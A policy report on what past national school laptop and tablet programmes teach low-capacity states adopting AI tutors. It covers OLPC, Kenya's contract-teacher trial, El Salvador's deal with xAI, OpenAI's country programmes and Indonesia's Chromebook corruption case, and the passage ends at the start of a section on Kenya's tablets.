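# What past school technology programmes teach about adopting AI in low-capacity states

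## What a national rollout is, and what makes a state low-capacity

A national rollout is a government programme that puts one technology into public schools across a whole country. Governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia have attempted many since the mid-2000s, mostly with laptops and tablets. Education ministries are now signing national agreements with AI companies.

A device programme gives laptops or tablets to pupils, teachers or schools. *One-to-One Laptop Programs in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Severin and Capota, 2011) defines the "one-to-one" programme, the form that spread through Latin America, as one digital device for each child, usually a laptop. A platform programme provides shared software, such as a national learning site that pupils open on whatever device they have. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, launched a charter for such platforms in March 2026 with two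 other UN bodies, UNESCO and the ITU. Its first principle is that public authorities should govern, finance and control the platforms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which usually run on the vendor's servers and reach the user over the internet. An AI tutor is a chatbot built on such a model that gives pupils explanations, questions and feedback.

### One Laptop per Child and the spread of school laptops

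In January 2005, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Nicholas Negroponte, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child (OLPC), a nonprofit that would design a $100 laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries and sell it to their governments. Its engineers built the XO, a laptop with a case sealed against dirt, a screen that children could read in bright sunlight and very low power consumption. Children were to use it to teach themselves and each other. Negroponte thought up to 150 million a year could ship by the end of 2007. According to *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2009 article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, only a few hundred thousand had shipped by June 2009.

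Price was part of the trouble. Governments paid about $200 a machine, and OLPC at first required orders of at least a million. It cut the minimum to 250,000 in April 2007 and later dropped it. A Nigerian president had pledged to buy a million, but the government did not honour the pledge after he left office, partly because the price had doubled. Libya had planned to buy up to 1.2 million, but its officials worried that the XO lacked Windows and that OLPC would not itself provide service, teacher training or upgrades. They chose the Classmate, a rival laptop from the chipmaker Intel, which cost more, at about $250, but Intel added donated machines and teacher training. India's education ministry stayed out, mainly because the same money could go to teachers, buildings and other materials.

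Most of the buyers who stayed with One Laptop per Child (OLPC) were in Latin America. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) puts the region's share of all XO laptops at 82 per cent, with 902,000 in Peru and 585,000 in Uruguay. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *The IDB and Technology in Education* (2014), 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries distributed nearly 10 million laptops in public schools between 2006 and 2012. OLPC did not make most of these. Severin and Capota counted about 835,000 XOs in the region as of 2010, and slightly over a million Classmates, a competing laptop. OLPC's idea of a cheap laptop for every child therefore probably spread further than its own machines, and the computer industry then competed to supply such laptops.

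Between 2020 and 2022, while the pandemic kept schools closed, the Dominican Republic distributed 1.5 million devices to students and teachers, Kenya 1.2 million tablets and Peru a million. Peru did so even though an experiment in its rural schools had found no gain in test scores from the XO laptop.

### State capacity and how to measure it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information and enforcement. A low-capacity state is a state, or a ministry within one, that often cannot carry out or enforce its own policies. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, distinguish state capacity from democracy, wealth and the quality of policies, since a government can carry out a bad policy well or fail to carry out a good one.

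In one experiment, researchers mailed ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. All of these countries had signed the same convention, which obliges them to return undeliverable letters within 30 days, so differences in written policy could not explain the results. Within 90 days, every letter had come back from Finland, Norway and Uruguay, and none had come back from 25 other countries. Those 25 included Somalia and Liberia, but also middle-income countries such as Egypt, Fiji, Ghana and Honduras. Income does matter, since fewer than one letter in ten came back from the poorest quarter of countries, but it doesn't fully explain the differences.

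Nobody mails letters to every country every year, so most comparisons rest on opinion. The best-known is the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, one of its six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover over 200 economies. It summarises perceptions of public services, the civil service, the making and carrying out of policy, and the credibility of the government's decisions. The opinions come from surveys of households and firms and from expert assessments, 35 sources in all across the six indicators. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, model each source's score for a country as

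y = α + β(g + ε)

where g is the country's true level of government effectiveness, which no one can observe, ε is the source's error, and α and β correct for the source's own way of using its scale. The estimate of g is a weighted average of the corrected scores, in which more precise sources count for more. It usually falls between –2.5 and 2.5. Since December 2025 the World Bank has also published a 0–100 version, on which 100 belongs to an imaginary country with the top mark from every global source.

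Each estimate has a margin of error of 1.64 divided by the square root of one plus the sources' combined precision, where a source's precision is one over the variance of its error. With ten sources that each have a precision of 2, the margin is 1.64/√21, or about 0.36 either way, so the ranges of two countries half a point apart overlap. The formula assumes the sources' errors are independent. If the experts behind several sources read the same newspapers, the real uncertainty is larger.

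Andrews and colleagues averaged this kind of data from three providers into a single scale, on which 0 is roughly Somalia and 10 roughly Singapore. Of 102 developing countries in 2012, they classed 8 as strong, 45 as middling, 32 as weak and 17 as very weak. The two biggest buyers of the XO laptop were both classed as middling, but Peru was just above the line for weak states and Uruguay just below the line for strong ones, so they were not equally placed to make use of the laptops.

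Capacity also grows slowly. Andrews and colleagues calculate that Bangladesh, at its recent pace, would need 244 years to reach the "strong" threshold, though they don't call this a forecast. The revised World Bank series is somewhat more encouraging, since Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in the global average for Government Effectiveness since 1996. Still, a ministry planning a rollout for next year will have to run it with roughly the capacity it has today.

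The larger weakness of all these scores is that they rate whole countries, while a rollout depends on the education ministry, its purchasing office and its district staff. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and holds free and fair elections for the largest electorate in the world, but its delivery of schooling, health care and water is, in Pritchett's word, "flailing". Its single score of 4.61 on the ten-point scale does not show this difference. Nor would a national score show that a middle-income state has a weak education ministry, or that a poor state has a strong unit somewhere inside it. The World Bank warns that its scores are "often too coarse" for designing reforms in a particular country, and Jiang and colleagues add that ideology, expectations and recent events can colour perceptions.

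### Randomised trials, and one that measured capacity

A randomised trial in Kenya shows that the same programme can turn out differently depending on which organisation runs it. A randomised trial assigns schools, classes or pupils by lot to receive a programme or not. Schools that volunteer for something new tend to differ from the rest already, perhaps in having a more energetic head teacher. With random assignment, the groups start out alike except for chance differences, so researchers can credit later differences to the programme.

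In 2009 the Kenyan government announced money for schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service and at lower pay. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the pilot in 192 primary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the education ministry, 64 to get one through the charity World Vision, and 64 to get none. The ministry and the charity offered identical contracts.

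Researchers report such results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 10 marks, a gain of 0.3 SD is 3 marks. That gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, ahead of 62 out of 100 pupils without the programme.

Test scores in the World Vision schools rose by 0.18 SD, which is 1.8 marks on the imaginary test and enough to move the average pupil to about the 57th percentile. The researchers could not distinguish the gain in the ministry's schools from zero.

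*The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, gives some likely reasons. Contract teachers were present in class 73 per cent of the time under the charity and 63 per cent under the ministry. Their pay was two months late under the charity and three under the ministry. Monitors reached 96 per cent of the charity's schools and 85 per cent of the ministry's. Another likely reason was political. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for all the contract teachers, and those the ministry had hired became less likely to believe that their jobs depended on their work. Bold and colleagues call their evidence on these causes tentative. Of the administrative failings, only late pay was associated with weaker results.

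J-PAL does report a gain of 0.53 SD where the ministry offered higher pay, trained the parents' committees and hired centrally. Only four schools had that combination, so the result could easily be due to chance. If the gain is real, it fits the idea that a state can be capable at some tasks and not others. A central office that already hires and pays thousands of civil servants may do those tasks well but be poor at supervising staff through a school committee 300 kilometres away.

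The trial also shows how other trials can mislead. Its random assignment was sound and the positive result in the World Vision half was real, but a minister who had seen only that half would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the ministry could do.

### The stages of a rollout

A rollout has seven stages, which draw on quite different parts of a government.

1. Decision: a president or minister commits the country to a product. Severin and Capota observed that short-term political goals and pressure from vendors frequently cloud the reasons.
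2. Purchase: officials write a specification, which is the part of a tender that sets out what the product must be or do, then invite bids and choose a supplier.
3. Contract: the government and the supplier agree on price and duration, and on who answers for repairs, training and data. Libya's doubts about the XO were largely doubts about this stage.
4. Classroom: teachers and pupils use the product, or they don't. Peru began its laptop programme without explaining it to the national teachers' union, whose members had to make it work.
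5. Evaluation: researchers or auditors find out what changed. It helps if someone has fixed the goal beforehand, and Severin and Capota found programmes that governments launched as education projects and evaluators then judged by social indicators.
6. Upkeep: somebody repairs, connects, updates and replaces. In the early Peruvian programme a family whose XO broke had to replace it, or the child went without. Software decays too. Business Focus' *A Third of Digital Learning Platforms Developed Worldwide During COVID-19 Pronounced Dead*, a May 2025 news report on a UNICEF study, describes a third of the national platforms from the pandemic years as closed, outdated or no longer fully working.
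7. Renewal or exit: the government buys again, changes supplier or stops.

Governments sometimes begin a national rollout before the pilot has ended. Kenya's education ministry started its contract-teacher pilot in June 2010. That October, a year before the pilot ended, it hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide under political pressure from outside the ministry.

The stages also differ in how many people they need. A handful of officials in the capital can make the decision and sign the contract. The classroom and upkeep stages need competent work from thousands of teachers, technicians and district officers, many of them hours from a paved road. Andrews and colleagues write of "skewed capabilities" in states that can routinely produce policies, programmes and projects but cannot implement them. Such a state will get through the first three stages without much difficulty, and may even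 look impressive doing so.

### How an AI service differs from a laptop

The XO laptop that arrived in a Peruvian village in 2009 held 39 applications and about 200 e-books. It had no internet access, and pupils could not install other software on it, so an official who had checked one machine knew what was on all of them. Officials cannot review an AI tutor in advance as they can an e-book, because it composes a new answer each time, in any subject, and no adult sees the answer before the child does. The vendor can also replace or adjust the model without notice and keep the same name, so the tutor that a ministry tested in March may not be the one that pupils use in September. For most low-capacity states, the service runs abroad, and pupils' questions are sent to servers that the ministry cannot inspect and its courts may not be able to reach. The government also rents the service, so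 the tutor stops working when the payments stop, whereas laptops already delivered keep working if the supplier is no longer paid.

*Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank case study of India and Nigeria, distinguishes these tools from an older generation of AI in schools. The older programs run on structured data and explicit algorithms, and developers tailor them to each subject. The new ones work "out of the box" across subjects and grades, but the quality of their output varies and they sometimes produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The study recommends smaller models that run offline where connections are poor. A small model on a school's own machine can do less than a frontier model, but it is closer to the XO because the ministry can keep it, test it and know that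 it will be the same next term.

AI also differs from earlier school technology at the first stage. Rural schools did not get laptops until a government bought them, but AI reaches schools without any official decision, because teachers and pupils with a phone and a connection start using chatbots and companies build AI into software people already have. This spread is hard to measure. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha cite estimates that 25 per cent of American teachers plan lessons with AI, but they found no comparable figure for most developing countries, so a ministry there may be deciding whether to introduce AI without knowing how many of its schools already have it.

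## How governments decide to adopt a technology

Governments often start with a school technology and then work out which of their problems it might solve. A company or lender may offer a minister a product, or a neighbouring country may set an example. In *From Access to Impact*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Curtiss Wyss and Olsen (2026) traced how this happens in South and Southeast Asia. They reviewed 57 publications from the previous eight years and held twelve interviews with people in governments, companies, research bodies and multilateral organisations. They conclude that motivation (why officials want a technology) and feasibility (whether schools can use it) usually outweigh sustainability (whether any benefit will last) and evidence.

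Twelve interviews can show how governments make these decisions, but not how often they make them that way. The interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them franker, but nobody can check their accounts against particular programmes. Most of the publications were in English, and the work was supported by the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region. The study may also overlook offers that ministries turned down, since these leave fewer traces than the ones they accepted. Still, the findings resemble what Severin and Capota saw in Latin America, where short-term politics and pressure from vendors shaped the laptop programmes.

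### Who raises the idea, and why

Large multinationals and development organisations usually deal with senior officials in the capital. Provinces and districts carry out what those officials agree to, both in centralised Viet Nam and in Sri Lanka, where local governments have more say. One interviewee described a ministry "excited to have the photo op", after which the district has to make the project work. A keen minister can therefore move a project quickly without having to check whether provinces and districts are ready for it.

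Ministers favour new technology for several reasons. Many believe it can bring good teaching to places that lack good teachers. Some want their country to look modern, or at least no less modern than its neighbours. An interviewee in Sri Lanka said officials there compare their results with Singapore's and feel they must catch up. A new government wants a project of its own, but ministers and senior officials change often, and their successors may drop it. Parents who hear about a product in another city sometimes ask for it.

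Officials who approve education technology programmes often have more confidence in the technology than the evidence supports. Curtiss Wyss and Olsen cite a 2024 survey by Yarrow and colleagues of senior officials in the education and finance ministries of Indonesia, Laos, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Of these officials, 88 per cent agreed that education technology had been effective in supporting learning while schools were closed for COVID-19, although the available evidence suggests otherwise, and 56 per cent believed that it helps all children to learn equally. The survey also found that officials "severely underestimate" learning poverty, which is the share of children who cannot read a simple text by about the age of ten.

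Some government officials became sceptical of school technology after watching remote schooling fail. In Viet Nam, where pupils sit high-stakes exams on paper, an interviewee said that people are very cautious about anything that might disrupt exam preparation.

### What evidence officials have

Officials have little evidence to go on, because few rigorous studies of school technology exist anywhere and even fewer come from these regions. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, estimates that products change every year and a half on average, so a careful trial may describe a version that the vendor no longer sells. Companies have little reason to pay for trials because ministries rarely ask for them. One company interviewee judged a product by usage figures and teachers' self-reports, and looked only at the highest-performing teachers.

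When they lack better information, officials rely on advertising, testimonials, advice from people they trust and the reputations of well-known companies. In Viet Nam, they prefer multinational companies for large investments. In another country, Microsoft had supplied the government's office software for decades. An interviewee said this gave its products an advantage in classrooms too, even where other products might have suited teachers better.

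Ministries ask practical questions about a product, such as whether teachers can use it without much training, whether it matches the curriculum and whether it will run on a slow connection. In Sri Lanka, new content has to work on Moodle, the learning platform the government already uses. But officials usually answer these questions only for the first year or two, and they are reluctant to try anything they could not later offer to everyone. Although this reluctance comes from a decent concern for poor and remote schools, it also discourages the small, cheap trials that could show whether a product is worth pursuing.

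### Free products and donor projects

Governments often decide based on cost, and many products are free at first. One interviewee said that a large technology company offered its systems to her country's education ministry for free, and that the ministry accepted without checking whether they fitted its existing systems or its data rules.

A free offer can help a company enter a market that a rival dominates, or test a product before selling it elsewhere. It also creates contacts and goodwill, which help when the ministry later has money to spend. Microsoft and Google have trained teachers in several of these countries to use their own tools. The training is useful, but it also means that a competitor must later persuade teachers to learn different tools.

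Development banks and foreign aid agencies similarly arrive with a preferred project, the money to run it and staff to advise on it. Because these funders aren't selling anything, officials worry less about their motives. One interviewee said funders "have huge power, because no ministry is going to say no". Another described a government running several donors' projects at once, most with overlapping aims and little coordination. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) shows AI arriving this way. In Lima the bank has supported an AI maths tutor and careers coach in 85 public schools, with about 4,500 pupils in their last year of secondary school. Its partners in this and related work include Anthropic, Microsoft and the Peruvian firm uDocz.

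Ministries rarely refuse technology they are offered, because refusing has immediate drawbacks and the burdens of accepting come later. A minister who refuses gives up money, equipment and outside experts, and may have to explain why to parents. Accepting brings the work of support and training and one more system that doesn't connect to the others, but this often falls on a successor or a district office. Refusing well also requires officials who can tell a poor product from a good one and point to a plan that the offer does not fit, and several interviewees thought that ministries had too few of them. Curtiss Wyss and Olsen advise governments to decline products that don't serve a stated purpose, even popular ones. This is sound advice, but ministries with the least capacity find it hardest to follow.

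Because One Laptop per Child charged for its laptops, India's education ministry weighed them against teachers and buildings and decided not to join the programme. A ministry that gets a chatbot for free lacks this safeguard, because it does not have to make that comparison.

### El Salvador and xAI

El Salvador's agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most ambitious of the new national deals. On 11 December 2025 xAI (2025) announced that it would put its chatbot, Grok, into more than 5,000 public schools over two years and give over a million pupils tutoring adjusted to their pace and level. The company and the government would also develop teaching methods, datasets and rules for other countries to use. The longer Spanish text in Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* also promised frameworks for governance, auditing and safety.

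The announcement did not include a price, a contract, terms for pupils' data or a plan for measuring what pupils would learn. According to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025), xAI did not explain the technical details either. Neither side appears to have published the contract since. In August 2026, Jen Kha, a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview that El Salvador had introduced Grok in its schools "for free", as Martínez reported in *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026).

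The motives resemble those in the Asian study. President Nayib Bukele has presented the government as an innovator since taking office, and in 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) describes a 2023 agreement with Google on digital public services and an official who calls the country "the World's AI Sandbox". In xAI's announcement, Bukele offered El Salvador as a "testbed for innovation", so the company gets a place to try its product as well as a client. Any comparison of suppliers would have had to consider that xAI had earlier in 2025 taken down posts in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler, according to Newsday. The promised audits will also depend largely on xAI's consent, because a decree in force from September 2025 bars the country's AI agency from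 ordering outside audits of a company's models or training data, according to PwC's *Disposiciones sobre implementacion de IA*.

El Salvador's AI programme started in ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, and grew into a pilot of 171. The tools come from xAI and two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), published by El Salvador in English, a website friendly to the government. The schools also got teacher training, new materials, better connections and closer monitoring. In June 2026, 1,198 of their pupils took PISA for Schools, which compares individual schools with international averages from PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. In September Bukele said the pupils' results were comparable with the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden, as Minero reported in *Nayib Bukele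 asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026).

The test cannot show that the tutors caused the result, though causing even half of it would be one of the largest successes in the history of school technology. Two days after the first reports, Bukele told critics that the 171 schools were not a representative sample, according to Carranza's *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (2026). The government had included them because they had basic infrastructure, an internet connection, and staff and families willing to take part. Bukele also said that the tutors alone did not explain the results. Schools with those advantages probably scored above the national average before the pilot began, and one test, taken by about seven pupils per school, cannot separate that earlier lead from gains made during the pilot. The national results published that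 same week don't show whether the tutors worked either. Scores rose by three points in maths and two in reading since 2022, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026), but pupils sat that test in 2025, when the programme had reached only a small fraction of the country's schools.

The expansion went ahead anyway. More than 1,000 schools had joined by September 2026, and Bukele promised to reach every public school within 18 months, or by about March 2028. That is a few months after the two-year period xAI announced. In October, Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) put the goal at about 500,000 pupils, half the number xAI had announced, though the two figures may not cover the same programme. All these counts refer to the wider reform, so we cannot tell from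 them how many pupils use Grok.

El Salvador's school reform is expensive even though the software is free. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for digital learning in the country's public schools, to run until 2031. Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation* lists the whole programme at $1,065 million. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has approved a separate $171.5 million programme for the school system. The World Bank releases its money as the government shows progress in learning, in institutions and in the "effective use of technology". These conditions give the ministry a reason to improve learning, but also a reason to keep the technology whether or not pupils improve.

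### OpenAI's Education for Countries and Kazakhstan

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers ministries a standard package called Education for Countries (OpenAI, 2026). It launched the package in January 2026 at Davos, where Negroponte had announced One Laptop per Child 21 years earlier. The first members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's association of university rectors. They get ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, as well as teacher training and help with research on learning. Teachers usually start first, and secondary pupils join through small pilots. The company published no prices.

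Four months later OpenAI (2026) reported on progress and announced that Singapore had joined. It said more than a million pupils and 100,000 teachers in Jordan had "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten of the educators who answered an early university survey reported higher productivity, with savings of about five hours a week. These figures come from the supplier. Like those Curtiss Wyss and Olsen found ministries relying on, they measure reach and satisfaction, not whether pupils learned more.

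Estonia's part of the programme should eventually produce better evidence. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are following more than 20,000 students over time, and OpenAI has committed to publishing the findings. Estonia also negotiated differently. Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, reports that the government started from a problem. A poll had found that more than 90 per cent of high-school pupils were already using chatbots for schoolwork, and officials worried that some were relying on them instead of thinking for themselves. Estonia pressed the companies to adapt their products, and Tartu's researchers worked with OpenAI on a version that answers a pupil's question with further questions. This approach required a poll, a foundation to run the programme and a university that could rework the product with the supplier, and a ministry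 without them will probably take the standard package.

Kazakhstan's deal with OpenAI shows how a private sponsor can act as an intermediary between the supplier and the state. It began with a memorandum of cooperation signed in November 2025, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to the United States. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*, the main agreement that followed is between OpenAI, the financial company Freedom Holding and an education firm, Bilim Group. It provides 165,000 free licences: 100,000 for teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges, 62,800 for university staff and administrators, and 2,200 for a technology hub in the capital. Pupils get none, and teachers keep all decisions about grades. Officials promised secure workspaces that comply with the country's data law. The article does not mention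 how long the licences stay free or who pays after that, which will matter once teachers have built their lessons around the tool.

By May 2026 more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training, equal to about half the licences. In the first month 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts, about 34 each, or one or two per working day. That is a respectable start, though a first month includes many people who are only curious. Nine in ten of the educators surveyed called the tool useful for their work. The government can still measure how it affects teaching before any pupil depends on it.

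### The case for moving fast

There are some good arguments for adopting AI quickly. The Estonian poll found that pupils are not waiting for permission to use chatbots, and they will continue to use them while a ministry spends a year studying the question. The ministry is therefore often choosing between chatbots that pupils use alone, which will write an essay on request, and a school version that involves teachers and may act as a tutor by asking pupils questions.

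Learning levels are also very low. According to the World Bank, three out of four 15-year-olds in Latin America do not reach a basic level in mathematics. The average Salvadoran completes 7.4 years of schooling, according to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*. On that average, a child now in fifth grade will have left school before a slow evaluation is finished. The usual remedy, more and better teachers, takes many years and a capable state. An AI tutor that cost almost nothing and worked moderately well would therefore justify considerable risk.

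How far these arguments apply depends on which schools get the technology first. Only 58 per cent of upper-secondary pupils in South Asia have internet access for learning, according to figures collected by Curtiss Wyss and Olsen, and younger and rural pupils have less. El Salvador's pilot chose schools that already had a connection. The children with the lowest scores are mostly in the schools that a fast rollout reaches last, so speed helps them less than the averages suggest. A free AI tutor may also do harm. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, warned in a post quoted by Singer that unguided use of AI "may actively de-skill students and teachers".

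The arguments support acting soon, but a government can do that without covering the whole country. Iceland responded to the same pressure by giving several hundred teachers access to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, keeping pupils out for the time being and asking university researchers to study the results. El Salvador could learn a great deal without slowing its rollout. It cannot reach its roughly 4,000 remaining schools at once, so some will wait a year or more. If the ministry drew lots to decide which of the schools that are ready to join go first, those still waiting would be a fair comparison group. This would require only a list of schools and a few rounds of testing.

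## How the purchase is specified, awarded and checked

Procurement, the public process by which a government buys the technology it has chosen, has four steps. Officials write a specification, award the contract to a supplier, inspect what arrives before accepting it, and keep records that an auditor can check. A mistake in the specification is the hardest to correct later, because even an honest tender and a careful inspection will get schools the wrong product if that is what the ministry asked for.

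### How Indonesia came to specify ChromeOS

Between 2020 and 2022 Indonesia's education ministry bought more than a million Chromebooks under a policy of equipping remote schools. Chromebooks are laptops that run Google's ChromeOS operating system and do most of their work online. ChromeOS is free, but the ministry also bought licences for Chrome Device Management, which lets administrators control many laptops from one place and which only Google can license. According to the court's figures in VOI's *Judge*, a news report on one of the verdicts, the licences cost about $44 million for 1.16 million laptops, or $38 each.

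Naming ChromeOS in a specification restricts competition. The purchase can still look open, because several companies make Chromebooks and can compete on price. But sellers of Windows laptops cannot take part, and Google supplies the operating system whichever manufacturer wins. Prosecutors accused two ministry directors of writing specifications that only the Chromebook could meet, according to The Star's *Indonesia court jails former officials at education ministry over Google laptop procurement* (2026).

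The ministry had several warnings. Its research team refused to recommend the Chromebook because it worked poorly in regions without internet access. The Star's *Tech consultant gets four years in prison in Indonesia's Chromebook graft case* (2026) reports that Ibrahim Arief, a technology consultant to the ministry, identified technical limitations in the devices but later supported them in presentations to officials. The judges who later tried the minister, Nadiem Makarim, found that he had disregarded advice from the ministry's legal bureau. They also found that he had ignored a policy of favouring domestic products and removed officials who opposed the Chromebook, as the Associated Press reported in WOKV's *Gojek co-founder sentenced to 10 years in Indonesia over school laptops corruption* (2026).

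Makarim disputes most of this. He says that the internal evaluations were out of date and did not suit the pandemic emergency, and that choosing a free operating system saved the state at least Rp3.6 trillion, about $200 million. He also says that senior civil servants handled the purchase and that he never signed anything to do with it. Google has said that Chromebooks can work offline.

That last point doesn't settle whether the laptops suited remote schools, since a laptop can switch on without a connection and still be of little use for lessons. According to Agung, a journalist critical of the verdict, one of the judges said that many Chromebooks could not work as intended because so many regions lacked internet access. A count of the schools affected would be better evidence than a judge's conclusion. The ministry could have found out whether the laptops would work in these schools before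 it bought any. It could have left the operating system open and required that pupils be able to complete a week's lessons and hand in their work without a connection. Any supplier, including one selling Chromebooks, would then have had to show this in a few villages. Arief says he did ask for the laptops to be tested first.

### The convictions

The Jakarta Corruption Court has convicted four people over the purchase. On 30 April 2026 it sentenced Sri Wahyuningsih, the ministry's former director of primary education, to four years in prison, and Mulyatsyah, who had run junior secondary schools, to four and a half. On 12 May it sentenced Arief to four years. The judges acquitted him of receiving kickbacks but found that he had gone beyond the role of a neutral consultant. Two of them dissented, arguing that his advice was not binding. An appeal court raised his sentence to five years, and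 on 30 November the Supreme Court upheld that sentence but cancelled an order to pay Rp5 billion (Ridwan, 2026, *Kasasi Ditolak, Ibam Tetap Divonis 5 Tahun Penjara di Kasus Chromebook*). A fifth suspect, a former aide to the minister, is still at large.

Makarim's case drew the most attention. He had co-founded Gojek, a ride-hailing company, and left it in 2019 to join the cabinet. Google invested about $787 million in Gojek's parent company, and prosecutors alleged that the Chromebook order was connected to the investment. Three former Google executives testified in April 2026. Scott Beaumont, who had run Google's Asia-Pacific business, said there was "no connection at all" (Karmini, 2026, *Google denies involvement in $125 million Chromebook graft case in Indonesia*). Google has also said that it licenses software and doesn't set the price of the laptops. Prosecutors did not charge the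 company.

On 30 June the court sentenced Makarim to ten years in prison for abusing his authority, but held that prosecutors had not proved the more serious charge of enriching himself (Asmara, 2026, *Gojek founder Makarim found guilty in Indonesia Chromebooks case*). It also fined him Rp1 billion and ordered him to pay Rp809.6 billion, about $45 million, in restitution. Prosecutors said he had gained that sum from Google's investment, so the order is odd in a verdict that did not convict him of enriching himself. According to Bernama's *Indonesia's Nadiem Makarim Jailed 10 Years In Chromebook Graft Case* (2026), the court found that he had received the money through Gojek's parent company. But it did not find that the laptop order had influenced Google. One of the five judges, Andi Saputra, would have acquitted him, noting that his meetings with Google had taken place openly at the ministry.

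Makarim denies all the charges. On 24 September the appeal court cut his sentence to nine years and the restitution to Rp548 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesia court reduces Gojek founder's sentence to 9 years in appeal hearing* (2026). The court upheld the finding that he had adjusted the tender requirements to favour Chrome, which benefited Google and restricted competition. His lawyers appealed to the Supreme Court on 16 October, and the prosecutors have appealed too.

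### What the state lost

Prosecutors and judges have given very different figures for what the purchase cost the state. The first figure below is from VOI's *AGO Expert Witness Affirms State Loss Must Be Real* (2025).

| Date | Who gave the figure | Loss (Rp trillion) | Laptop prices | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Prosecutors, to the press | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| At the trials | Prosecutors, in court | 2.18 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
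| 12 May 2026 | Court, convicting Arief | 5.26 | 4.64 | 0.62 |
| 30 June 2026 | Court, convicting Makarim | 1.56 | 1.56 | none |

For its May figure, the court assumed that the ministry overpaid by Rp4 million on each of 1.16 million laptops. The June figure, as Bernama reported it, equals the prosecutors' estimate for the laptops alone, or about Rp1.3 million each. AsiaOne gives the court's figure as $125 million, which is roughly the prosecutors' total. On Bernama's figure, the same court gave two estimates of the overcharge on the same laptops within seven weeks, one about three times the other.

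Nobody seems to have had a reliable price for comparison. Prosecutors accused the ministry of buying without a proper price evaluation or market survey, according to The Indonesia's *Nadiem Makarim placed under house arrest* (2026). But the government auditor who calculated the loss for them admitted in court that he had not used a market survey either, and had relied on his own assumptions about suppliers' profit margins. Makarim's side says the prices were below market. Metro TV's *Dihukum 9 Tahun Penjara, Nadiem Ajukan Kasasi ke Mahkamah Agung* (2026) reports that his lawyers also say the suppliers set the prices in the state's electronic catalogue, an online list from which officials order. A few dozen price quotations, collected in 2020 and filed with the contract, would have done more to establish whether the prices were fair than several years of litigation.

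The audits conflict as well. Makarim's lawyers said two government audits had cleared the purchase before prosecutors named him as a suspect (Suhenda, 2025, *Lawyer says Nadiem's Chromebook project cleared in two state audits*). The audit that prosecutors relied on came from an agency whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. In February 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that only the independent Supreme Audit Board may declare a loss to the state. In April a deputy attorney general told prosecutors to keep using figures from other bodies.

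The legal scholars Simon Butt and Tim Lindsey set out these problems in New Mandala's *The Nadiem trial and Indonesia's "rubber" anti-corruption laws* (2026), written before the verdict. Their main criticism is that the law allows courts to convict an official who had no corrupt intent and gained nothing, provided that the state lost money and someone else benefited. They write that prosecutors often need only show that a cheaper way existed, or that the official did not choose the lowest bid. A commentator who disclosed having worked for Gojek concluded on the University of Melbourne site Indonesia at Melbourne (2026) that no honest official in the country can now feel completely safe.

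The evidence that the specification was bad is much stronger than the evidence of a crime. The ministry's own researchers had warned against the Chromebook, and the finding that the requirements favoured one product has survived an appeal. The size of the loss and the minister's personal gain are far less certain. The case may still lead other officials to make worse purchases. If choosing anything but the lowest bid can lead to prison, a careful official will choose the lowest bid, even when products vary greatly in quality. Accepting a free product will look even safer, because the state cannot easily lose money on something it did not pay for.

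### Kenya's tablets

When awarding a contract, officials choose between suppliers by rules they announced beforehand, and losing bidders can complain. Indonesia's electronic catalogue was meant to simplify this, but it did not prevent collusion. A court jailed two suppliers for 5.5 and 6.5 years in a case involving 4,230 Chromebooks for 282 primary schools in East Lombok district. Prosecutors alleged that the pair had decided in advance which four companies would get the orders, according to VOI's *Two Chromebook Laptop Providers in NTB Sentenced*.

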